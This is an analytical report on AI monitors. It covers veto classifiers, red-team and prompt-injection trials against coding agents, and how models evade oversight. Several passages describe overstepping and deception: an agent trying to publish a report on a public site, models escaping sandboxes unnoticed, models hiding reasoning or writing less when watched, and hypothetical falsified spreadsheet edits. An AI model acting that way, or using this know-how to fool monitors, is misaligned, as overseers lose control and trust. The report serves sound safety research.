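A larger share of a monitor's blocks are correct when attacks are more common, as the earlier table of one million actions showed. The best threshold may also change. Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary requests heavily, partly because real attacks are rare, and that weighting would be harder to justify during a wave of attacks.

A monitor that adjusts its threshold to live traffic is at greater risk when harmful requests become more common. Suppose a developer keeps adjusting the threshold so that the monitor blocks 2% of all requests. If 1% of requests are harmful, the monitor could in principle catch them all. If the share rises to 5%, it can catch at most 40% of them, because it still blocks only 2% of all requests.

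Shire and Kim used unlabelled traffic to carry a threshold across a model update. The method worked well when 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after the update. When the share rose to 5% after the update, recall on one of their datasets fell to between 20.5% and 22.9%. Setting the threshold on known harmless prompts avoids this problem, since the number of attacks in the traffic doesn't affect that threshold.

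### Apollo Research's held-out attacks on auto mode

The best test of transfer for a reviewer of tool calls is Apollo Research's work on auto mode. Over two weeks, the British AI safety company inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The attacks covered data theft, safety-related threats and many other kinds of failure. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, with recommendations, and withheld another set.

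Anthropic strengthened the classifier mainly by adding the context about repositories and destinations described earlier. Apollo then tested it on the attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

Anthropic doesn't give a separate miss rate for the held-out set. If that set also began at 12%, the new rate would be 0.5 × 12% + 0.02 × 88%, or about 7.8%. That is close to the combined figure, so most of the improvement seems to have carried over to attacks Anthropic couldn't have tuned against. This makes sense because an upload's destination helps the classifier classify many uploads correctly, including ones unlike any earlier attack.

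However, the same company created both sets, so they may share assumptions about what an attack looks like. The test shows transfer to new examples of roughly the same threats, which is weaker evidence than transfer to a new kind of harm would be. Anthropic also didn't report how the changes affected harmless actions in this test.

### Synthetic and real test cases

Anthropic warns that the 7% is not auto mode's miss rate on real traffic. Apollo designed its attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses, and they were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. Real cases may still be harder to catch, because a real overeager action often looks like a reasonable way to finish the task, while an attack written for a test usually has an obvious harmful purpose. In earlier results, auto mode missed 17% of real overeager actions but only 5.7% of synthetic data thefts. The two sets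 tested different harms, however, so they don't isolate the effect of using synthetic cases.

Synthetic tests are most misleading when the training data come from the same process. If a language model writes both, the monitor may learn only the kinds of attack that model tends to write, yet appear to recognize attacks in general. *Fence* (2026) avoids this by training small classifiers partly on synthetic examples and testing them only on real queries labelled by people. Its test set for prompt injection contained 467 safe queries and 114 unsafe ones. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes tests on six threats that were found in a product's real traffic and were new to all the guard models compared.

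Few developers have enough real examples to test a veto monitor on the rare and serious actions it is meant to stop. Anthropic, for example, had only 52 real overeager actions to test auto mode on.

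## Can these monitors be evaded?

A monitor can miss an unfamiliar case by accident, but evasion is a harder test because an opponent deliberately looks for cases the monitor gets wrong.

A monitor's opponent may be a user who wants forbidden output, such as instructions for a weapon. The user writes the prompt, reads the reply and can try again. The opponent may also be an outsider who uses prompt injection against someone else's agent, for example to steal data. The outsider needs no account with the AI company, but can't watch the agent work and may learn only whether the data arrived. Or the opponent may be the model itself, which writes the action that the monitor judges and often the explanation that comes with it. Companies have paid many people to act as users seeking forbidden output. Most of the evidence about models evading monitors comes from tests in which researchers told the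 model to try.

### Fixed tests and opponents who adapt

A miss rate on a fixed collection of attacks is an average over the kinds of attack in it:

miss rate = Σ_k q_k · m_k

Here q_k is the share of attacks that belong to kind k, and m_k is the share of those that the monitor misses. If there are 100 equally common kinds, and the monitor catches every attack of 99 kinds and none of the other, its average miss rate is 1%. But an opponent who tries the kinds one by one in random order will find the missed kind in about 50 attempts on average, and can then get through every time. The opponent cares about the largest m_k and how long that kind takes to find, which can't be determined from the average miss rate alone.

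According to *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), one monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the researchers generated them.

Google's selected probe for Gemini missed only 2.4% of existing jailbreaks. But Kramár and colleagues, whose monitors Google has put into service, state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks. They cite research arguing that doing so is extremely difficult, if not impossible. They also report early success in using AlphaEvolve to automate adaptive attacks, which may make such attacks easier.

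Anthropic's red-teaming of its Constitutional Classifiers had more encouraging results, even though the attackers could adapt. The two findings may not conflict, because Anthropic's red-teamers were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many harmful requests, whereas an attacker beats Google's monitor by getting one harmful prompt through.

### Planted text: the Trajectory Labs trials

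Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic commissioned, ran the largest published comparison of reviewers under prompt injection. In July 2026, it ran 72 scenarios ten times each on the then-current versions of Claude Code and Codex. In real use, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as data theft or financial fraud. Anthropic didn't see the scenarios beforehand.

| Model and mode | Attacks that succeeded |
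|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 with auto mode | 0% |
| Recent Claude models with permission checks off | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Full Access | 19.03% |

The Claude models resisted almost every attempt even without a reviewer. If the 0.09% success rate covers the same three models, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts. Auto mode therefore had almost nothing to stop, and the trials can't measure how well it would protect a model that was easier to fool.

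The number of successes fell from 137 without Auto-review to 42 with it, a drop of about 69%. Some of that drop may be due to the sandbox, because Full Access removes both the sandbox and the reviewer. OpenAI's red-teaming also found cases where Auto-review could be misled into approving a command, and Trębacz and colleagues say they are working on fixes.

If all 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, at 95% confidence. But the ten runs of each scenario have a lot in common, and counting each scenario as a single trial raises that limit to about 4%.

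Trajectory Labs optimized the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and no one adapted them to the systems in the table. The attacks might work better on later Claude models than on an OpenAI model, or worse if Anthropic had since trained away the weaknesses they relied on. Both products used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs built, so the trials left out the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

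The 5.83% is an average too. The 42 successes could come from 42 scenarios that each worked once in ten runs, or from four scenarios that worked every time and one that worked twice. In the second case, an attacker who used only the four reliable scenarios would succeed at will.

Besides its classifier, auto mode uses a probe to defend against planted text. The probe scans the material the agent fetches, and if it detects what looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the software adds a warning before passing the material on.

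### When the model is the opponent

An overeager agent usually doesn't try to hide what it is doing. At Anthropic, after an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier could see the destination in the command, and auto mode blocked the attempt.

Scheming is a different problem, in which a model pursues its own aim and hides it from the people overseeing it. Trębacz and colleagues have this problem in mind when they warn about Auto-review, which judges only requests to leave the sandbox.

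Suppose an agent falsifies a few figures in a sales spreadsheet that it has permission to edit. The edit doesn't cross the boundary, so the reviewer never checks it. The damage comes a week later, when a manager, not the agent, acts on the figures. A more accurate reviewer at the same boundary would not help. Auto mode has a similar gap for edits to project files. It relies on programmers to review and reverse them, which works well for honest mistakes but less well for changes that a model has designed to escape notice.

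In response, OpenAI adds other kinds of monitoring, including monitors that read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. OpenAI also watches for attempts by Codex to game the reviewer.

### Training a model against its monitor

Penalizing a model in training whenever a monitor raises an alarm can teach the model to evade the monitor. The model can avoid the penalty either by behaving well or by misbehaving in ways the monitor doesn't recognize, and training rewards both equally.

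Suppose a model earns 1 for finishing a task with a forbidden shortcut and 0.8 on average for attempting it honestly, and loses 1 whenever the monitor flags the attempt. If the monitor catches a certain shortcut with probability r, the shortcut earns

1 − r

on average. A shortcut that the monitor catches 90% of the time earns 0.1, so training makes it rarer. One that the monitor catches 10% of the time earns 0.9, more than honest work, so training makes it more common. By the end, the monitor raises few alarms, which is also what the developer would observe if the model had given up shortcuts entirely. The developer has lost a source of evidence as well as a safeguard.

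A veto monitor can create the same pressure even if no one adds a penalty. If it runs while the agent is in training, each block can keep the agent from finishing a task and earning the reward. Using the monitor only in deployment avoids this, provided that later training doesn't reward the model for actions that got past the monitor.

OpenAI has committed not to train directly against the written reasoning of its frontier models. It accidentally broke this commitment once, when its training graded some models' reasoning. The company investigated and concluded that the effect on monitoring was unlikely to be substantial. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* found the evidence mostly persuasive, estimating that it removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

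Training can also make a model easier to monitor. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe rewarding a model for reasoning that is informative about its own output. The training uses no monitor, so the model isn't rewarded for satisfying one. They tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors, in one case through training against a monitor, and the reasoning became more useful in all three. The models were prepared for the experiment, so the result shows that such damage can be at least partly repaired, but not yet that the method would work on a frontier model.

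### Written reasoning is becoming less revealing

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs. But this works only if the model writes down the relevant reasoning. A model might be able to solve the problem without writing out its reasoning, or to leave out the revealing parts.

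In March 2026, it seemed unlikely that models could evade monitors by controlling what they wrote in their reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* tested 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks, each of which combined an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as writing it only in lowercase. No frontier model followed the instruction more than 15.4% of the time, and the lowest score was 0.1%. Models often noted in their reasoning that they were failing to comply, but still didn't correct it.

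By September, this reassurance was out of date. Forkast reported that models' control over their own reasoning rose from 16.1% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% in GPT-6 Astra, at matched lengths. When testers prompted Astra to evade oversight, a monitor that read only its reasoning had a recall below 11%, compared with nearly 100% for Astra's predecessor. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra-class models could evade such monitors under adversarial conditions. It said the evidence came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade them, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall.

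AISI published its own results on December 2. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening, and Taylor and colleagues found that some had weakened faster than they expected. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 gives the main figures in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

To measure reasoning without writing, the researchers gave models math problems and didn't let them show any working. They rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need. Astra solved problems at about the 40-minute level, while no earlier model they tested had got beyond about 6 minutes. Both figures are estimates, but *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* found a similar level for Astra, probably 15 to 40 minutes, on a wider set of tasks. The team behind that paper had previously predicted that models would reach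 30 minutes only around the end of the decade.

The researchers also asked models to omit specified content from their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty doing it consistently over tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, and AISI has no figures on how often models omit such content in ordinary use.

In a third test, the most directly relevant to veto monitors, models tried to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. An unreleased model code-named DERWENT, the newest AISI tested, did so in 32%.

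The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos refused to try. If it refused at the same rate in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs there. The version AISI tested was a pre-release one with its safeguards off. These results measure what the model can do when asked, and are a poor guide to how often it would try unprompted. Still, a monitor that works only if the model doesn't try to evade it adds little protection.

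Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being watched. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told about a monitor. Both effects make it harder to predict from tests how well a monitor will work in actual use.

### Why better models are harder to read

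OpenAI's November 2026 study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues), examined what affects a model's ability to solve problems without written reasoning and its ability to control what its reasoning contains, across several stages of building a model. It found that the first ability improves with some changes in architecture and with lower perplexity in the base model, the version that exists before a developer trains it to be an assistant.

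Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ_i log p_i)

Here N is the number of tokens and p_i is the probability the model gave to the token that came at position i. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it 1/2 has a perplexity of 2. Lowering perplexity is the main purpose of the first stage of training. If Wang and colleagues are right, developers make models harder to monitor just by improving that stage. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected further evidence for the link and urged all frontier companies to publish their own evidence.

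The study found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over its reasoning. In OpenAI's March tests, however, one small model's control had fallen more than tenfold during reinforcement learning, so the effect seems to depend on the model or the kind of training. Wang and colleagues describe both abilities as imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent.

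This weakens the extra monitoring that OpenAI recommends for cases Auto-review can't catch. It takes no information away from Auto-review itself or auto mode's classifier, since neither reads the agent's hidden reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical essay on the LessWrong forum, argues that OpenAI has no promising backup if the extra monitoring fails, though it notes that the company is investing in other methods.

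### Making evasion expensive

Supporters of these monitors mostly accept that a determined opponent can evade any one of them. They argue that a monitor can be useful without being impossible to evade, and that in real systems an opponent has to get past more than a single classifier.

One defense against evasion is to use several layers of monitoring. OpenAI monitors its internal agents first with activation probes, then with a model that reviews the agents' actions, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and finally people. An opponent has to get past every layer, but layers that share a weakness will fail together.

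Developers can also retrain a monitor once they know about an attack, as Anthropic did within weeks for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier. Unlike training the model against the monitor, this doesn't reward the model for evading it. But if an attack succeeds without the developer noticing, the developer has no examples of it to train on.

Limits on repeated attempts make it harder for an opponent to search for an attack that works. In the example with 100 kinds of attack, someone who gets only ten tries has a 10% chance of finding the one that works. Auto mode and Auto-review already have such limits, and a company can also suspend a user who keeps sending suspicious prompts. Kramár and colleagues see their probes as a supplement to measures aimed at users. But people can share what they find, so one success may spare everyone else the search. Limits on each user also do little against an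 outsider whose planted text reaches thousands of people's agents at once.

Making a monitor harder to evade helps more against some harms than others. Someone seeking a weapon needs many detailed answers, so an obstacle that adds days of skilled work to each answer may be enough to make them give up or get caught. The same obstacle helps less against someone stealing passwords, who needs to succeed only once.

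In AISI's sandbox test, the monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complex actions, and the high evasion rate came from the weakest sandbox. This suggests that strengthening the sandbox can also help the monitor, because a model that has to do more to escape gives the monitor more to detect.

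## Does self-monitoring differ from external monitoring?

Several layers of monitoring add little protection if they all fail on the same cases. A model that judges its own actions seems to be the extreme example, since the mistake that led it to propose an action may also lead it to approve that action. How serious this risk is in a given design depends on what the monitor has in common with the model that acts.

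A monitor and the model it monitors can share weights (the parameters a model learns in training), the conversation they read, activations, and a training goal (the behavior that training rewarded).

| Monitor | Weights | Conversation | Activations | Training goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-critique in the same conversation | Same | All of it | Same | Same |
| Same model in a fresh conversation | Same | What the software passes on | Recomputed from different text | Same |
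| Fine-tuned copy of the agent | Mostly the same | What the software passes on | Recomputed, and somewhat altered | Partly the same |
| Probe on the agent's activations | A few of its own | All of it, indirectly | Same | Different |
| Different model from the same developer | Different | What the software passes on | Different | Often similar |
| Model from another developer | Different | What the software passes on | Different | Often similar |
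| Fixed rule | None | The facts the rule mentions | None | None |

Only the first row is self-monitoring in every sense. The same model in a fresh conversation has the same weights, but it receives the action as text from someone else rather than as its own previous reply. A fine-tuned copy starts with the agent's weights, and its developer then trains it to judge actions. It becomes less like the agent with more training, but there is no exact point at which it becomes a different model. A probe reads the agent's own computation, but it was trained only to match labels, so its training did not reward it for finishing the agent's task.

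A monitor that is a different model from the same developer shares no weights with the agent, but the developer has probably trained both on much of the same data. Using another developer's model doesn't fully solve this problem, because models from competing companies learn from overlapping public text and can also run in the same software with the same instructions (Ghanem, 2026, *Builder, Defender, Breaker*).

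### One action in three positions

Khullar and colleagues tested the effect of the conversation by having ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rate the same action in different places. In the "same turn" format, the model wrote something and rated it within one response. In the "previous turn" format, the action appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In the baseline format, the user presented the action in a fresh conversation.

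The researchers also varied who had actually produced the action. A model judged its own work in on-policy tests and work from another model or a person in off-policy tests. A test still counted as off-policy if the conversation presented that work as the model's own. Self-attribution bias is their term for a model's tendency to rate an action more favorably when the conversation presents it as the model's own.

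The clearest results come from software patches, because the researchers could run tests to see which ones worked. When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a fresh conversation, its AUROC was 0.99. This fell to 0.89 when it rated them in the same turn it wrote them, and to 0.92 when it did so in a later turn. At 0.99, a faulty patch is rated above a working one in about 1 of 100 random pairs, and at 0.89 in about 11. GPT-5 raised its ratings mainly for the faulty patches, the ones a monitor needs to catch.

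Another test used code repositories with planted comments that encouraged insecure programming. The researchers kept only the patches in which a model had followed the comments, then asked models whether to approve each patch. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve a patch when it was presented as their own.

Similar effects appeared when models used email and other tools. The most extreme were Claude Opus 4's reversed ratings of document leaks, mentioned earlier. Some reversals went the other way, but they were five to ten times less common.

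Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason longer before rating the security risk of code did not consistently reduce the bias. Telling a model who had written a patch also made little difference. In a fresh conversation, a model's average rating typically differed by less than half a point out of ten between prompts that attributed the patch to the model itself, to another model or to nobody.

The tasks were short and the prompts simple, so the size of the effect in a long agent session is unknown. The bias was weaker and less consistent when models answered exam and ethics questions. The newest models in the study are from 2025, and later models may differ.

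### Why tests on other models' actions hide the bias

Developers usually test a monitor on a fixed collection of labelled actions, because they can reuse it and compare results. Most of those actions come from people or from models other than the monitor. Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches with an AUROC of 0.99 in both the same-turn and later-turn formats, so testing it this way would not reveal a problem with self-monitoring.

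Suppose a monitor rates the quality of patches from 0 to 10, and the software blocks any patch that scores below 5. In a test on 100 faulty patches from another model, 60 score below 3, 30 score at least 3 but below 5, and 10 score 5 or higher, so the software blocks 90. If the monitor rates its own faulty patches 2 points higher than it would rate the same patches from another model, the middle 30 pass, and its recall falls from 90% to 60%. The developer chose the right threshold for the test, but the test didn't include the monitor's own patches, which it would judge in use.

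The same problem may affect *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026), which seems to favor self-review. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documents and presentation scripts, and compared a review in the session that produced the work with a review in a fresh session. The fresh review had an F1 of 28.6% and the same-session review 27.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Because Song had inserted the errors, the model wasn't judging its own mistakes. If the results for code apply here, this test would understate the advantage of a fresh session.

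A second review in the same session did significantly worse than the fresh review, with an F1 of 21.7%. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) describes related work in which a second round of review increased false positives by 62%. So a monitor that repeatedly asks the agent "Are you sure?" may add mistakes without adding much scrutiny.

### Position, weights, or both?

These results at first suggest that where an action appears in the conversation matters more than shared weights. GPT-5 had the same weights in all three formats, but its ratings were worse only when the patch appeared as its own work in the conversation. A developer could therefore avoid this bias by copying the action into a fresh conversation, which takes some extra computation but doesn't require buying or training another model.

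The off-policy results complicate this explanation. If position alone caused the bias, Claude Sonnet 4 should have favored GPT-5's patches when they appeared as its own earlier replies, but it didn't. Comparing these two models can't separate authorship from other differences between them, but Khullar and colleagues also tested many pairs of authors and judges and found that the bias was strongest when both were the same model.

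For code, the bias seems to occur only when the model produced the action and the conversation presents it as the model's own. Removing either condition mostly removes the bias. The presentation is easier to change, so it matters more in practice, but it isn't the whole cause. But in a set of computer-use scenarios that the models hadn't produced, they still rated some risky actions as safer when the conversation attributed those actions to them.

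A fresh conversation also doesn't correct a misunderstanding that comes from the model's weights. If a model wrongly believes that a certain command is reversible, it will probably believe this in every conversation.

### When two monitors miss the same case

Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions, and either can block an action alone. A harmful action gets through only if both miss it. If their misses are independent, 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of harmful actions get through. If they always miss the same actions, 10% get through, the same as with one monitor.

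Most pairs fall somewhere in between. With a miss rate of m for each monitor and a correlation of φ between their misses,

joint miss rate = m² + φ · m(1 − m)

| Correlation φ | Joint miss rate | Missed out of 10,000 harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100 |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 325 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 550 |
| 1 | 10% | 1,000 |

Even a modest correlation between the two monitors' errors more than triples the number of harmful actions that get through. Correlation also reduces mistaken blocks, but this benefit is smaller. If each monitor blocks 0.5% of harmless actions, the pair blocks almost 1% of them when their errors are independent and 0.5% when their errors are identical.

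Two monitors' errors can be correlated even if the monitors share no parts, because some cases are hard for any monitor. Suppose each monitor misses 2% of the half of harmful actions that are easy to recognize and 18% of the other half, for an average miss rate of 10%. Even if the monitors err independently within each half, they jointly miss 0.5 × 0.02² + 0.5 × 0.18², or 1.64%, instead of the 1% expected if their errors were fully independent. Ghanem traces this reasoning to 1980s research on software reliability, including an experiment in which 27 programs written separately from one specification failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict.

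### How often do language models err together?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. In one dataset, covering 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed. In another, covering 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

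After accounting for accuracy, models from the same developer agreed on their errors 2 to 7 percentage points more than models from different developers. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. Choosing a monitor from another developer should therefore help a little, but the best models may still tend to make the same errors, whoever developed them.

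Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that removes the agreement expected from accuracy alone. The simpler measure on which they built it is

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two models agree here when both are right or both are wrong. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of questions. If they actually agree on 91%, k is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. For two monitors with the same miss rate, k on harmful actions equals φ in the table above, so if each misses 10% of harmful actions and k is 0.5, both would miss the same 5.5%. The researchers' own measure also includes whether two models make the same mistake and how much probability they give it.

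Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when the comparison included only models from different developers. They also had nine models judge written answers without seeing the correct ones. After controlling for accuracy, all nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, but on the multiple-choice version, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and Llama scored 51%.

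Later studies found that different models also make similar mistakes in forecasting and law. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, compared with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

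These figures can't go directly into the joint-miss formula for a veto monitor. They come from forecasts and exam questions rather than proposed actions, and Kim and colleagues measured which wrong answer two models chose, not how often both were wrong. A monitor that only allows or blocks can miss a harmful action only by allowing it, so two monitors that both miss it always give the same wrong answer.

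Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, studied actual approval decisions by twelve monitors that checked whether an agent should make a payment. Each monitor ran on one of four small models and read one of three sources: an invoice, the company's own record of the supplier, or the supplier's website. Across pairs of monitors, how often both failed under attack had a rank correlation of 0.698 with whether they read the same source, but only 0.010 with whether they ran on the same model.

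Part of this result came from the test's design, because an attacker who corrupted one source could mislead only the monitors that read it. But real systems have the same structure. Three models from three developers can all approve the same fraud if they read the same forged invoice, while one model that checks three separate records may catch it. Much of what makes monitors fail together may therefore belong in the "conversation" column of the table above. In Anthropic's cascade, a probe and a text classifier also made usefully different mistakes, even though the probe reads the agent's own activations.

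### What can a model report about itself?

Self-monitoring can have an advantage over external monitoring. If a model has some access to its own internal states, it might notice that it is acting on a guess or pursuing an aim that its written reasoning leaves out. An external reviewer would have to infer this from the text.

To test for such access, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, changed models' activations and asked whether they noticed. The method first finds a list of numbers, v, that represents a concept such as bread. This is the model's activations when a prompt asks about bread, minus its average activations when prompts ask about other words. The researcher then adds v to the activations h at one layer while the model answers a question:

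h′ = h + α · v

Here α sets the strength of the change. The model is told that a researcher may have injected a thought, and is asked whether it detects one and what it is about. An answer counts as a success only if the model reports the injection before it mentions the concept, because after mentioning the concept it could work out the answer from its own words.

Claude Opus 4.1 correctly reported injected thoughts about 20% of the time at the best injection layer and strength. It reported none in 100 trials without an injection. The same injections didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, which suggests that they didn't just make it more likely to agree. Lindsey still calls the ability highly unreliable.

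Other researchers have reproduced the basic result in openly available models.

| Study | Model | Injections detected | False reports without an injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | About 20%, with the concept named | 0 of 100 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | 4% to 54%, depending on the layer | 0 of 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | 4% to 32%, depending on the layer | 0 of 50 |
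| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 0% |

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that models often detected that a concept had been injected without being able to identify it. Qwen named the right concept in at most 14% of trials at any layer, and three-quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". At many layers, it was just as likely to report an injection when the question was about a different model, so its answers there probably reflected a general shift toward answering "yes". At other layers, it was more likely to report an injection when the question was about itself.

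*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces the ability to detect injections to the later stages of training. Before those stages, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not one had occurred. In the finished model, suppressing the internal signal for refusal raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, with false reports in 7.3% of trials. This suggests models can detect more than they normally report.

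### Introspection or a sense that something is unusual?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object that a model could pass Lindsey's test just by detecting that something is odd. They added trials that changed only the prompt, telling the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B both reproduced Lindsey's result, but they often reported these prompts as injected thoughts too. When offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, neither model could reliably tell a manipulated prompt from an injected thought. The researchers couldn't run the test on the Claude models that Lindsey used.

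In small models, the effect may not even be a sense of oddness. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that an injection raised the score for "Yes" just as much when the model was asked whether people can breathe underwater without equipment.

Researchers disagree about whether detecting an anomaly counts as introspection. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) says it does if the report depends on the internal change and the model doesn't simply turn that change into an answer. For a veto monitor, what the model can detect matters more than whether it counts as introspection. Detecting something unusual might justify asking a person, but it wouldn't show whether the user had authorized a deletion.

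Evidence from outside the injection experiments is mixed as well. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that learned to predict its own behavior better than a second model trained on records of that behavior. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of their own answers helped predict their later behavior more than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. But in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), models did no better than chance at judging how much randomness a setting had added to their own output.

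The detection rates are far too low for a monitor that can block actions. Recall was 20%, which would be low even if the injected concepts were harmful intentions, and most were ordinary words. Zero false reports in 100 trials is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, several times auto mode's false-positive rate of 0.4%.

In ordinary use, when nobody is altering the activations, a second copy of the model could recompute them if it received the same conversation in the same layout, as noted for probes. Any special access therefore comes from having the weights and the layout, and isn't limited to the running agent. But that layout presents the action as the model's own, which is when self-attribution bias appears. Khullar and colleagues produced their later-turn results in roughly this way, by inserting a recorded patch as the model's earlier reply.

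Another of Lindsey's experiments suggests why the bias might depend on real authorship. Lindsey forced models to answer with an unrelated word, then asked whether they had meant to say it. They usually called it an accident. When Lindsey injected the matching concept into the activations from before the answer, Opus 4.1 more often accepted the word as intended. Injecting the concept after the answer did not have this effect. The model apparently used its earlier activations to decide whether the word was its own. If models do something similar when they rate actions, they could distinguish patches they wrote from patches written by others, and be lenient only with their own. Nobody has yet shown that this mechanism causes the bias.

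### The argument that no sharp line exists

Since monitors can share so many things with an agent, the distinction between self-monitoring and external monitoring may seem arbitrary. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A monitor can share weights, a conversation, activations or a training goal with the agent, in many combinations.
2. Each kind of sharing comes in degrees. A developer can fine-tune a copy briefly or at length, and can give a reviewer one line of the conversation or all of it.
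3. A monitor that shares none of them can still make the same mistakes as the agent.
4. No particular amount of sharing makes a monitor suddenly unreliable.
5. Therefore "self" and "external" are two ends of a range, and neither word tells a developer whether to trust a monitor.

The table of designs supports the first two premises, and the studies of correlated errors support the third. The fourth is the weakest, because a single change, moving GPT-5's patch from a fresh conversation into its own previous reply, made the ratings clearly worse. At least for this bias, the conversation boundary is a fairly sharp line, although it separates two uses of one model rather than two models.

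Self-monitoring and external monitoring can differ greatly even if no exact point separates them. For example, a fixed rule that compares a bank account number with a company record won't repeat a language model's misreading of an email, although it will fail if the record is wrong.

### Measuring independence

The best reply to the argument accepts that independence is a matter of degree, and proposes to measure it. Ghanem does this for pairs of systems, with one that produces flaws and one that should catch them. Applied to an agent and its monitor, the measure is

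ρ = (miss rate on the agent's own harmful actions) / (miss rate on harmful actions from elsewhere)

If the monitor misses 10% of harmful actions from other sources and 30% of the agent's own, ρ is 30% divided by 10%, or 3. A value of 1 means the monitor misses both at the same rate. A value below 1 means it misses a smaller share of the agent's harmful actions than of those from other sources, which a developer might achieve by choosing a monitor whose weaknesses differ from the agent's.

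The ratio is specific to each pair of agent and monitor, so a monitor can be independent of one agent and closely tied to another. A developer would have to measure it again after replacing either the agent or the monitor. The ratio also applies in the same way to every design in the table. Self-critique with a ρ near 1 would be more independent in practice than a rival company's model with a ρ of 3, though a developer would still need to know how often each misses harmful actions overall.

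ρ is hard to measure because the two sets of actions must involve similar harms and, apart from the effect of their origin, be equally difficult. Dividing auto mode's miss rate on real overeager actions by its miss rate on synthetic examples of data theft gives 3, but that isn't a valid ρ because the two sets test different harms. Even if the sets matched, there are so few real actions that the ratio could be anywhere between about 1.6 and 5. Ghanem's broader claim that AI systems which build, defend and test software will fail together is still a hypothesis, because nobody has measured all three roles at once.

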